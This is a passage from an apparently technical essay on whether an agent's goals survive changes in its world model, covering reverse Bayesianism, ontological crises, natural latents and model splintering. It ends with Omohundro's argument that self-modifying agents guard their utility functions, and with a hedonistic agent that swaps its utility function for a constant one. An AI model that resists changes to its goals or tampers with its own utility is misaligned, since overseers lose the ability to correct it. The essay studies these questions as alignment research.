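Behaviour also depends on how likely the agent thinks each possibility is. Ordinary Bayesian updating rules out possibilities and rescales the rest, so it has no way to add one. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for adding possibilities. When a new one appears, the agent lowers the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion, so their odds relative to each other stay the same.

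Suppose a forecaster who has never heard of snow assigns probability 0.2 to a dry day and 0.8 to a rainy day, so the odds of dry to rain are 1 to 4. The forecaster then learns about snow. If snow gets probability 0.1, dry falls to 0.18 and rain to 0.72. If snow gets 0.5, they fall to 0.1 and 0.4. The odds remain 1 to 4 in both cases.

The rule follows from an axiom about preferences. If two plans have the same result in every new state, the agent must rank them as it did before the discovery. For example, the forecaster was indifferent between a plan worth 4 on dry days and one worth 1 on rainy days, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If both plans are worth nothing in snow, the forecaster must still be indifferent. So 4 × P(dry) = P(rain), and the odds of dry to rain are still 1 to 4.

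Karni and Vierø also assume that the agent's ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes doesn't change, so the new utility function extends the old one. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) report in *Reverse Bayesianism* that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later showed this assumption was redundant, because it follows from the other axioms. Either way, the stability of the old utilities comes from the axioms, so the theorem gives no evidence that any particular agent will keep its goals in this sense.

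In a later paper, Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who in 1966 called a theory "remarkably empty" if knowing all of a consumer's preferences among existing goods reveals nothing about their preferences once a new good is added. Reverse Bayesianism does better because it carries over the old odds and attitudes to risk, but it doesn't determine the probability of snow. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either.

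Past surprises can help fill this gap. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) studies rules for predicting novelty, including one that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan published in 1838. After *T* observations, De Morgan's rule gives something new a probability of 1/(*T* + 1), and gives each known thing the number of times it has occurred divided by *T* + 1. After two dry days and eight rainy ones, a forecaster using the rule gives dry 2/11, rain 8/11 and something new 1/11. If it snows on the eleventh day, the probabilities become 2/12 for dry, 8/12 for rain, 1/12 for snow and 1/12 for another novelty, so the ratio of dry to rain stays at 1 to 4.

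The forecaster can thus prepare for something new without being able to name it. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend this to goals. Their agents expect to discover outcomes they can't yet imagine, and assign those outcomes a utility in advance. Such an agent already has an attitude to novelty in general, which an observer could compare with its later attitude to nuts.

### Adding a state or splitting one

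A discovery can add new states or divide old ones. For Karni and Vierø, a state specifies what each available act would lead to. A mouse with two acts (left and right) and two outcomes (cheese and nothing) has 2² = 4 states. If it discovers a third outcome, crumbs, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If it instead discovers a third act, dragging, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits into one where dragging leads to cheese and one where it leads to nothing.

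Columbus's voyage is their example of a new outcome, since nobody planning it could have listed a new continent among the results. The invention of financial options added a new act, another way to make familiar gains and losses. When states only split, the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the old state. The theory doesn't determine how that probability is divided, so the mouse may begin with any opinion about whether straws work.

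It isn't always clear whether a new state has been added or an old one has been split. Snow looks like an addition if the forecaster's old states were "dry" and "rain". But the forecaster could equally have called the second state "wet", in which case snow splits it. Suppose snow gets probability 0.1 either way.

| Treatment of snow | Dry | Rain | Snow | Dry to rain | Dry to wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
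| Before | 0.20 | 0.80 | (absent) | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Added to "dry" and "rain" | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4.56 |
| Split off from "wet" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1 to 3.5 | 1 to 4 |

No row that includes snow keeps both old odds. A rule that required keeping the old odds between every pair of old propositions would force the forecaster to give snow probability zero. The philosopher Richard Bradley had endorsed a general version of reverse Bayesianism. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem for it and argues that no plausible restriction gives the right results. Mahtani suggests looking at the attitudes an agent is already disposed to have towards propositions it hasn't yet thought of. For example, a forecaster might have been disposed all along to count snow as wet weather.

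Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, accepts that Mahtani's cases are a problem and proposes that the agent first work out how its new possibilities relate to the old ones, and only then extend its probabilities to cover them. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether snow splits "wet" before applying any rule about odds. de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that discoveries always split an existing possibility, because becoming aware means learning to tell possibilities apart, and that orthodox Bayesian theory can handle this without amendment. But then the old list needs an entry such as "anything else", with enough probability to leave room for snow.

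A different objection is that a discovery can be evidence about old possibilities. Halpern and Piermont's *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) describes an observer who sees someone acting strangely and concludes that the person is irrational. The observer then becomes aware of a fact they had never considered. Even before working out what the fact explains, the observer may reasonably think the person had a good reason after all.

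As an illustration, suppose the observer is 80% sure of having thought of everything. The chance that the other person is rational is 0.1 if the observer has thought of everything and 0.9 if the observer has missed something, so the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Discovering a missed fact rules out the first case and raises the probability to 0.9. The odds of "rational" to "irrational" have moved from about 1:3 to 9:1, even though both were on the old list. Halpern and Piermont's own rule gives agents placeholders for facts they suspect they are missing, and a discovery replaces one of these placeholders.

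Other rules allow a discovery to eliminate old states. Karni and colleagues imagine an injured athlete considering a painkiller. The athlete is sure to miss next month's competition without the drug and expects an even chance of competing with it. Then the athlete learns that the drug is addictive, so taking it rules out competing next month and may end their career. One old state becomes impossible and one new state appears. The revised rule preserves odds only among old states that are still possible. Only one is still possible here, so there are no odds to preserve, much as there was nothing to compare when two utility functions shared one outcome.

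*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) covers cases where a discovery arrives together with evidence about it. A patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor then explains that C has two variants and that tests have ruled out the second. The patient splits C into two parts of 1/8 each, removes one, and rescales the rest to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A remains twice as likely as B, but C is less likely than before. If the patient had thought the second variant much more common than the first, C's probability would have fallen further. When the evidence rules out part of every old possibility, the only remaining constraint is that anything with probability zero stays at zero.

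Applying any of these rules requires someone to decide how the new list of possibilities relates to the old one. Reverse Bayesianism is a reasonable default when a discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities, but Halpern and Piermont's example shows that a change in the old odds isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Trades before and after a discovery

Another way to justify keeping old preferences is to show that an agent without them will lose money. Suppose an agent trades food for tokens.

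1. It has a nut, prefers cheese, and pays one token to swap the nut for cheese.
2. It discovers that jam exists.
3. It now prefers nuts to cheese, and pays one token to swap back.

The agent ends up with the nut it started with and two fewer tokens. By its preferences at either time, it would have done better to refuse both trades. Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*.

An agent that kept the same utility function over combinations of nuts, cheese and tokens could not lose in this way. Each trade it accepted would raise its utility under that function, so it could never return to its starting point with fewer tokens. However, the argument does not limit how much the agent likes or dislikes jam, as long as it then trades consistently.

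The agent that lost two tokens may not have done anything wrong. If jam goes well with nuts, a nut in a world with jam may be a different outcome from the nut the agent gave away, and worth the two tokens. An observer who counts every such difference will never find a loss, so the argument works only if the observer first decides which differences between outcomes count.

Thornley also points out that if an agent doesn't know in advance which trades it will face, a bad result doesn't necessarily mean its preferences are defective. An agent that had never thought of jam could hardly have known that jam would change its mind. Anyone sure of profiting from the change must have known something the agent did not.

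The same limit applies to changes in probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays ten tokens on a dry day and nothing on a rainy one, and the seller refunds the price in any other weather. If a forecaster's odds of dry to rainy weather are 1 to 4, the ticket is worth two tokens, and at even odds it is worth five. If the forecaster will move to even odds on learning that snow is possible, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from the forecaster for two tokens beforehand and sell it back for five afterwards. The forecaster then loses three tokens in dry or rainy weather and breaks even in snow. But if the odds had moved the other way, the bookmaker would have lost. The bookmaker can be sure of a profit only if the direction of the change is predictable.

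Such arguments can therefore count against a forecaster who plans to change the old odds on hearing of a new kind of weather, but not against one who changes them for a reason nobody foresaw. The standard arguments about how to respond to new evidence, whether based on betting or accuracy, all support the same rule. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew applied them to growing awareness and found that they no longer all supported the same rule.

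### Whether coherence theorems constrain agents

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that an agent that does not maximise expected utility must follow a strategy that is worse than another by its own standards. Thornley denies that any theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns which preferences a utility function can represent and does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, assumes complete and transitive preferences.

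Completeness is the condition most in doubt. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But they might well still have no preference, in which case they have a *preferential gap*. An agent that has just discovered jam could easily have such a gap between jam and cheese.

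An agent with gaps in its preferences can fall into a money pump. It swaps cheese for jam, then jam for a slightly smaller piece of cheese, because it has no preference between the options in either swap, and it ends up with something worse than it started with. Thornley replies that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. This policy blocks the second swap, and refusing that swap goes against none of the agent's preferences, since it doesn't prefer the smaller piece to the jam.

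The policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down requires a record of what the agent has turned down. An agent that edits its memory, or hands over to a successor without passing on the record, could trade away its cheese a little at a time. Thornley's proof that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences also assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming. Suppose it gives up cheese for jam, the jam unexpectedly spoils, and its only options are a crumb of cheese or nothing. The policy forbids both, because both are worse than the cheese it turned down.

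Critics replied that the theorems exist and apply to agents that are coherent in a certain way, and that Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already made the more modest claim that an agent has a reason to become more consistent when it notices it is wasting what it cares about. On this view, there is pressure towards goal-directed behaviour even if no theorem guarantees it.

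Thornley is right about what the cited theorems prove, but Grace's argument doesn't depend on them. Neither position settles whether an agent will keep its goal when its options change. The four conditions apply to preferences at one time, so an agent can satisfy all of them on Monday and Tuesday even if its utility functions on the two days are unrelated. Gaps in an agent's preferences also make it harder to tell whether its goal has changed. An agent that had no preference between jam and cheese may later prefer jam. An observer who had assigned both the same utility would record a change of goal, though the agent has reversed none of its earlier preferences.

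### Values for whatever the agent can express

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach needs a list of final outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed an alternative that attaches utilities to propositions, such as "I get cheese". If *A* and *B* can't both be true, the value of "*A* or *B*" is their average, weighted by probability:

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [P(*A*)*U*(*A*) + P(*B*)*U*(*B*)] / [P(*A*) + P(*B*)].

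The AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, recommends this approach because the agent never has to evaluate a complete description of the world. Such descriptions may not exist, since any proposition might allow further detail. A mouse can value cheese without having an opinion about molecules. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, add that the approach can include propositions about the agent itself and doesn't require the agent to consider events it takes to be impossible.

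The averaging formula also restricts the values an agent can give to finer distinctions. Suppose getting cheese is worth 10, and the mouse then learns to tell fresh cheese from mouldy. If 80% of cheese is fresh and fresh cheese is worth 12, mouldy cheese must be worth 2, because 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. If the old and new preferences only had to agree on the outcomes they share, fresh and mouldy cheese could each have any value.

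The restriction holds only if the value of getting cheese stays at 10, and there may be good reason for that value to change. Suppose it falls to 8. This could be a change of belief, if the mouse has learned that 40% of cheese is mouldy but values fresh and mouldy cheese as before. It could also be a change of goal, if the mouse has come to dislike mould so much that it now values mouldy cheese at −8. The value of "I get cheese" is the same in both cases.

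Separating beliefs from goals is harder here than in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, where the probabilities are given. Suppose one observer says that the mouse thinks cheese and a trap equally likely and gives them utilities 1 and −1. Another says that the mouse thinks cheese three times as likely as the trap and gives them utilities 2/3 and −2. The second account comes from the first by the formulas

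P′ = P × (1 + *U*/2) and *U*′ = *U* / (1 + *U*/2),

which leave the ranking of every proposition unchanged, however detailed, provided that all the original utilities are above −2. Preferences among propositions therefore can't show which observer is right. Comparing an agent's utilities before and after a change then requires a further assumption about its beliefs.

In a review of Demski's essay, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that agents need a way to handle changes in how they represent the world, but she finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey and Bolker's framework. She says a full solution would specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions and how observations change their values. She also argues that there is no need to abandon utility functions, because her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, handles the problem while keeping them. In the later essay *Coherent Care*,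 Demski still leaves to future work a theory in which the set of propositions can differ between an agent's states.

### Weighing past, present and future utilities

The approaches so far look for one utility function that lasts through the change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew instead considers people whose values change, for example when they start a new career or have a child. He proposes that a person should decide using a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Stability is then a matter of degree, because the person can give more or less weight to what they used to want.

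The main difficulty is that the utilities of different selves have no common scale. Suppose that someone's present self assigns utility 1 to a city job and 0 to a farm job, while their future self assigns 0 to the city job and 2 to the farm job. If the two selves' utilities are averaged with equal weights, the farm wins by 1 to 0.5. But dividing the future self's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, and the farm's average then falls to 0.1, so the city wins. The average is meaningless until something fixes how the two scales compare.

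An observer could put the two selves' preferences on a common scale by using two outcomes that both selves know. If the difference between those outcomes matters equally to both selves, the observer can set it to 1 on each self's scale. The assumption of equal importance is plausible for, say, a mild headache and its absence, but harder to defend for the things that a person's change of values has affected most.

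Discovering a new outcome adds a further difficulty, because a past self that had never heard of the outcome has no utility for it. The person can leave that self out of the average or guess what it would have wanted, and the two methods may favour different choices. If an agent can alter its own utility function, its decision also affects some of the future selves in the average.

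## Translating a utility function into a new description of the world

When an agent replaces its whole model of the world, the outcomes in its old and new models may have nothing in common, which creates an ontological crisis. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no atoms. The agent then can't calculate the utility of any state it can represent, so it can't plan.

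### De Blanc's translation

The old and new models have the same form. In each, the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action *x*, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on *x* and the previous state. The matrix *T*ˣ contains these probabilities. The agent then receives a signal whose probability depends on the new state, and the matrix *A* contains the signal probabilities. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

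The translation map φ runs from the new model to the old. It gives each new state *s* a probability distribution over old states *o*, and the new utility is the average of the old ones:

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) *U*₀(*o*).

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones and asks how well each model can simulate the other. For example, one can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the starting state with φ, applying the old model's transition and translating the result back with ψ. The best pair of maps minimises

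Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, summed over the starting states. (The printed formula has an extra map in the two signal terms, so the sizes of its matrices don't match. The version here follows the paper's verbal description.)

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search from random starting points found several locally best pairs of maps, and the best pair from ten runs gave the translation below. The last column adds a second utility function, not in the paper, that gives one point for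 each step to the right.

| New square | Old square | Utility of being at the right end | Utility of steps to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions a less natural possibility, that it wants to stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought. In the old corridor, "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same square. The map favors the first reading because the agent's signals differ between the ends and the middle.

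The translation is less accurate in the middle. Moving right from the third of the five squares takes the agent to the fourth, but the prediction made through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36 and the fifth 0.50. Translating the third square to the old model and back returns it with probability 0.28, although de Blanc describes such round trips as nearly recovering the original information. The loss doesn't matter for the original goal, since every middle square has utility 0. With the second utility function, however, the translation makes steps in the middle worth half as much as steps at the ends, though nothing about the new corridor justifies the difference.

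### Where the translation fails

Sometimes several maps fit equally well. Suppose that an agent's old model contains two rooms that look identical, and its only action is to go through the door between them. It wants to be in room P. Its new model also has two identical rooms, S and T. Matching P with S and matching P with T both give a perfect score, but the agent would seek S and avoid T under the first map, and do the reverse under the second. De Blanc requires the choice of map to ignore the names of states, so a better search couldn't break the tie. The agent's memory of which room it started in might break it, but the criterion doesn't use that memory.

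A different failure occurs when nothing in the new model corresponds to what the old utility function valued. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, asks what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. De Blanc's method always gives an answer, because φ must send every new state to some old state. A bad score may serve as a warning, but even a perfect score can be misleading. Suppose the person thought a bell usually rang when the ghost was happy, and then learns that the wind rings it. If wind and calm alternate just as the ghost's moods were supposed to, the best map sends "windy" to "happy ghost" with no error, and the person's new goal becomes windy weather.

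Two old states can also turn out to be the same. Suppose a space traveller assigns utility 1 to being at the Evening Star and −1 to being at the Morning Star, expects to remain at whichever it reaches, and then learns that both are Venus. If the two old states produce the same signals, the map has to give Venus a probability *p* of being the Evening Star, and the only part of the score that depends on *p* is −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*). This is lowest at *p* = 1/2, so Venus gets utility 0, and the traveller becomes indifferent to a place it had strong reasons both to visit and to avoid. Averaging settles the conflict, but the fit between the models gives no reason to prefer it to, say, keeping the higher utility.

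### Following the old concept

One response is to find out what the old concept referred to and keep valuing that. This is difficult, but refusing to translate a goal can be worse than translating it badly. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they let it consider only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, the simplest hypothesis it can consider is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum world. It then tries to make diamonds outside the supposed simulation.

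The same entry suggests identifying diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This lets the agent change its theory of what diamonds are made of, provided its models represent causes in a searchable form. But the camera and the lamp also cause the picture, so the agent needs some way to choose among the causes. Tying goals to causes also doesn't help in the bell example. Wind caused the person's belief in happy ghosts, so the goal would again become a liking for wind.

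Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* instead proposes that if something you value turns out to consist of other things, you should by default value those things in the same way. For example, someone who values warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles should go on valuing it, because the moving particles *are* the heat. If they had previously believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, they should translate the liking for warmth they had before adopting that theory, rather than look for the nearest existing fluid. This rule avoids the mistake with the bell, since ghosts don't consist of wind.

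The rule helps less when the new parts don't line up with the old concept. Someone who valued the "heat" of both chilli peppers and fires will find that the two have little in common physically. A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old goal didn't distinguish between them. Arbital also accepts that an agent that stops caring about warmth after learning physics would be just as consistent as one that continues. The rule is therefore a recommendation about which values to keep, and it isn't evidence that an agent has kept them.

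An agent could ask its programmers about hard cases, but "programmer" is also a concept in its old model, so that concept may need translating too. A commenter on Arbital's entry thought this worry was overstated, because the agent could relearn the concept under the new physics in the same way it first learned it. That is a good reply for concepts learned from examples, but it doesn't resolve cases like carbon-14, where the original examples fit both answers.

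### Goals about things nobody observes

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values mostly concern *latent variables*, which people infer rather than observe directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables. Someone might want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even though they may never find out. This is different from wanting to believe that the friend is happy.

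This makes it risky to learn a person's goal from their judgements. If an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds, people will give low ranks to worlds with visible mass graves. The AI may then learn to prefer worlds where killings stay out of the news. Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour also reveals its goal only partially, because its choices depend only on its estimates of the latent variables. If it can't affect a stranger's happiness, its choices don't reveal how much it cares about that stranger.

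The essay treats the variables in a person's model as pointers. The problem is to determine what, if anything, they point to in the world or in another model. The essay states this problem more than it solves it, but it explains why defining the goal over the agent's inputs fails and why a better model of the world doesn't help by itself. An AI that uses the person's model will make the person's mistakes, but the person's goal may not be defined in a better model.

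A reviewer of the essay suggested defining the agent's utility function on a deliberately vague model that never changes. Every detailed hypothesis the agent considers must come with a map into this model. For de Blanc's corridor, the vague model could have only a left end, a middle and a right end, and a step right from the middle could lead either to the middle or to the right end. Corridors of four and five squares both fit this model, so "be at the right end" carries over exactly, and nobody has to search for a map after the discovery.

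The drawback is that somebody must choose the vague model beforehand, and the agent will interpret everything in terms of it. If the corridor turns out to be a loop, every square is in the middle, so the agent has nothing to aim for. The reviewer's approach also does not specify what the agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but assign different utilities.

### Abstractions that different models share

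Translation would be easier if some concepts were bound to reappear in any good model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that this is true of a certain kind of latent variable. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

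- Mediation: once you know its value, *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out its value from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. You can estimate it well from any reasonably large region of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed motion in one region gives you almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

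By the theorem, if Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable Bob might use that satisfies mediation. To prove the exact version, we start with redundancy, which means that Alice's variable equals both some function *f*₁(*X*₁) and some function *f*₂(*X*₂). Once Bob's variable is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. Two quantities can be both equal and independent only if they are constant, so Alice's variable is constant given Bob's, which makes it a function of Bob's.

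The converse also holds for latent variables that satisfy mediation. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since it accounts for everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers this case, her variable must be a function of *X*₁. It must be a function of *X*₂ for the same reason, so it must be natural.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of the theorem for approximate cases. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side comes up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second batch, so seeing that batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's result. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about that result.

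If an agent's utility depends only on a natural latent variable, these results remove the need to search for a map. The classical agent that wants to control temperature can adopt any quantum model that makes the same predictions about two regions of the gas and explains their connection, because such a model must contain the temperature, at least approximately. With the two identical rooms, no signal reveals which room the agent is in, so "being in room P" isn't natural and the theorem doesn't apply. Giving no answer here is better than de Blanc's method, which gives one of two opposite answers.

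The theorem doesn't cover many goals. No one could work out the vanished friend's fate from two separate observations, and Wentworth and Lorell note that some pairs of observations have no natural latent variable. The theorem also preserves information without determining what is worth caring about. If two long recordings of the bell each reveal whether the ghost is happy, the ghost's mood can be a natural latent variable that translates perfectly into the presence of wind.

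*Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* shows by counterexample that two agents can make almost the same predictions without having almost the same natural latent variables. This sensitivity is sometimes reasonable, since one decisive experiment can give scientists good reason to divide up a system differently. But an agent that improves its predictions only slightly can lose the guarantee that its old concepts will translate. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial fix. If a latent variable is approximately natural for a weighted mixture of several models, and remains so when the weights change, it is approximately natural for each model separately. An agent unsure which model is right could therefore prefer goals that depend on such variables.

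Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, explained for a wider audience in *Condensation*, has a similar purpose. It treats concepts as a way of storing information so that it is easy to retrieve when answering particular questions. According to *Condensation and relevance*, the theory also starts from agreement on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and is meant to show that agents who agree on these will share more abstract concepts. In both theories, part of the description has to stay fixed for the rest to be translatable.

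### Stopping when concepts come apart

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed that an agent should notice when its old goal has become ambiguous, then act cautiously or ask for help. He calls this kind of ambiguity *model splintering*. Suppose a factory robot gets one point for each "rube" it finds. In training, every rube is a red, smooth, dark cube, and every other object is a blue, furry, glowing egg. Many reward functions match on all these objects but differ on new ones.

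| Reward function | Red, smooth, dark cube | Red, furry, dark cube | Blue, smooth, dark cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if smooth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The robot's reward has splintered if simple extensions of the old reward function give clearly different results in the new model. The more they differ, the more careful the robot should be. It has to decide only the cases it meets, so it doesn't need a definition of "rube" that works in every possible world. If people remove the odd objects before they reach the robot, it may never have to decide any.

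The restriction to simple extensions is essential because, without it, the robot could always consider a reward function that treats one particular rube as an exception, and every goal would splinter whenever anything new appeared. But which extensions count as simple depends on the features the robot already uses. The robot can also miss a problem if its features never change. For example, a program that learned from pictures of black cats and white dogs may sort animals by colour and so confidently call a white cat a dog.

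A chain of small changes can hide an ambiguity in the goal. Suppose the robot first represents only colour. It moves to a factory where colour and shape vary independently, and the simplest extension of its reward is to keep counting red objects. It then learns to represent shape, and the simplest extension is still to count red objects. Neither step looks ambiguous. But if the robot had compared its final model with the training data, it would have found that "count cubes" fitted just as well. An agent that changes many times should therefore check each new model against the situation in which it got its goal, not only against the previous model.

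Asking people works best when they already have a definite preference but haven't expressed it. If they have never considered furry red cubes, or disagree about them, their answer creates part of the goal. The robot may then have a clear goal that the original training didn't determine.

### When goals shape the states

All these proposals start with a model of the world and define the goal in terms of it, but an agent's goal may also help determine which states it distinguishes. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the agent ranks equally belong to the same *telic state*. If you only want to reach the park, all routes there belong to one state. If you also want coffee on the way, that state splits into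 routes that pass the café and routes that don't.

On this definition, an agent's goal determines its telic states, so two agents that can have the same experiences but divide them into different telic states must have different goals. But agents with different goals can also divide their experiences in the same way, as do a mouse that prefers cheese to no cheese and a mouse with the opposite preference. An observer who knew only how an agent divided its experiences could therefore detect some changes of goal but not a complete reversal.

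This theory ranks the agent's own experiences, so it avoids the crisis but is open to de Blanc's objection to goals about inputs. It has no obvious way to represent the wish that a vanished friend is happy, as opposed to the wish to receive good news about them.

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues for a looser connection. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when planning lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she would choose differently if she asked "spicy or not?". Her old values survive in how she divides up her options. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent, whereas the usual view is that she has new values and an outdated way of thinking. Aronowitz also thinks Masha could reasonably resolve this ambivalence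 by changing either her explicit values or how she divides up her options.

The argument depends on where such divisions come from. A designer who builds a robot to escape from mazes can choose its reward first and then work out the most useful set of states, so the states merely reflect the reward. People also get their divisions from language, culture and their own past. For example, French speakers tend to see a new event when a moving object changes direction, while German speakers tend not to. Aronowitz concludes that human divisions contain information about values that is missing from current rewards, and that these divisions are part of what a person values. The second conclusion needs more support than the first, since old habits can carry information about someone's former values without being values themselves. The argument also doesn't apply to ideal agents, which could consider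 every distinction without effort.

In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza wants to protect birds and is buying windows. He compares single-pane with double-pane windows, although he knows that a visible coating matters more. To add some numbers, suppose that 60% of double-pane windows and 50% of single-pane ones have the coating. Choosing double-pane gives him a 60% chance of a coated window, but he could have been certain of getting one by asking about coatings. If a reminder gets him to ask from then on, it seems simplest to say that he cared about birds all along and planned badly. If he keeps forgetting, it becomes more plausible that he doesn't fully care.

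The same test could apply to an agent that has replaced its model of the world. An observer might translate its utility function perfectly and still find that the agent makes different choices, because it now compares different options. If the agent returns to its old choices when someone points out the distinctions it used to draw, probably only its representation of the world changed. If it still ignores them, then on Aronowitz's view its goal has changed too, even though every number in the utility function is the same.

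## Theorems about agents that rewrite themselves

An observer who can compare an agent's goals before and after a change can then ask whether the agent will tend to keep the goal it has. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expects that it will, because the effects of self-modification last. He points out that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient will perform better from then on, so almost any goal gives it a reason to modify itself. But a modification that subtly changes its goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. If an arsonist gets a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, for example, the agent will destroy what it now values. The agent therefore has a reason to guard its utility function.

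Omohundro allowed three exceptions, which arise because an agent has to store its utility function physically. If an agent's goal is to maximise the time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it should overwrite the function. If the function takes up a lot of memory, the agent might delete parts it never expects to use. In the third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might add to its utility function a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and show the change to its rivals, because they are less likely to attack an agent that really wants revenge.

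In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) used "drive" for a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He doubted that designers could stop an agent from modifying itself by giving it an aversion to doing so, because the agent could build a second program to run the modified computation, or add a new layer on top of its old code and edit only that layer.

### Three ways to value the future

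Everitt and colleagues tested the argument with agents that choose a move and their next policy or utility function at the same time. To choose, an agent needs a value for each such pair. If *h* is the history after the agent's move and the next input, the value is

E[*u*(*h*) + γ*V*(*h*, π)],

where *u* is a utility function, *V* is the value of everything that follows under policy π, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later utility less weight. The formula leaves open whether *u* and π are the agent's present ones or the ones it is about to adopt. Everitt and colleagues compare three answers:

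- A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have at the time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will stay in force.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts its actions from the policy it will actually have.

A two-step version of the icy corridor, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows the difference. The mouse makes two moves, with fresh cheese each time, and gets cheese with probability 0.7 if it goes right and 0.3 if it goes left. Cheese is worth 1, and there is no discounting. When the mouse makes its first move, it may also replace its utility function with one that always equals 1. If it does, it has no reason to prefer either direction at the second step, so assume that it flips a coin and gets cheese with probability 0.5.

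| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice | Expected cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Replace | 1.2 at most |
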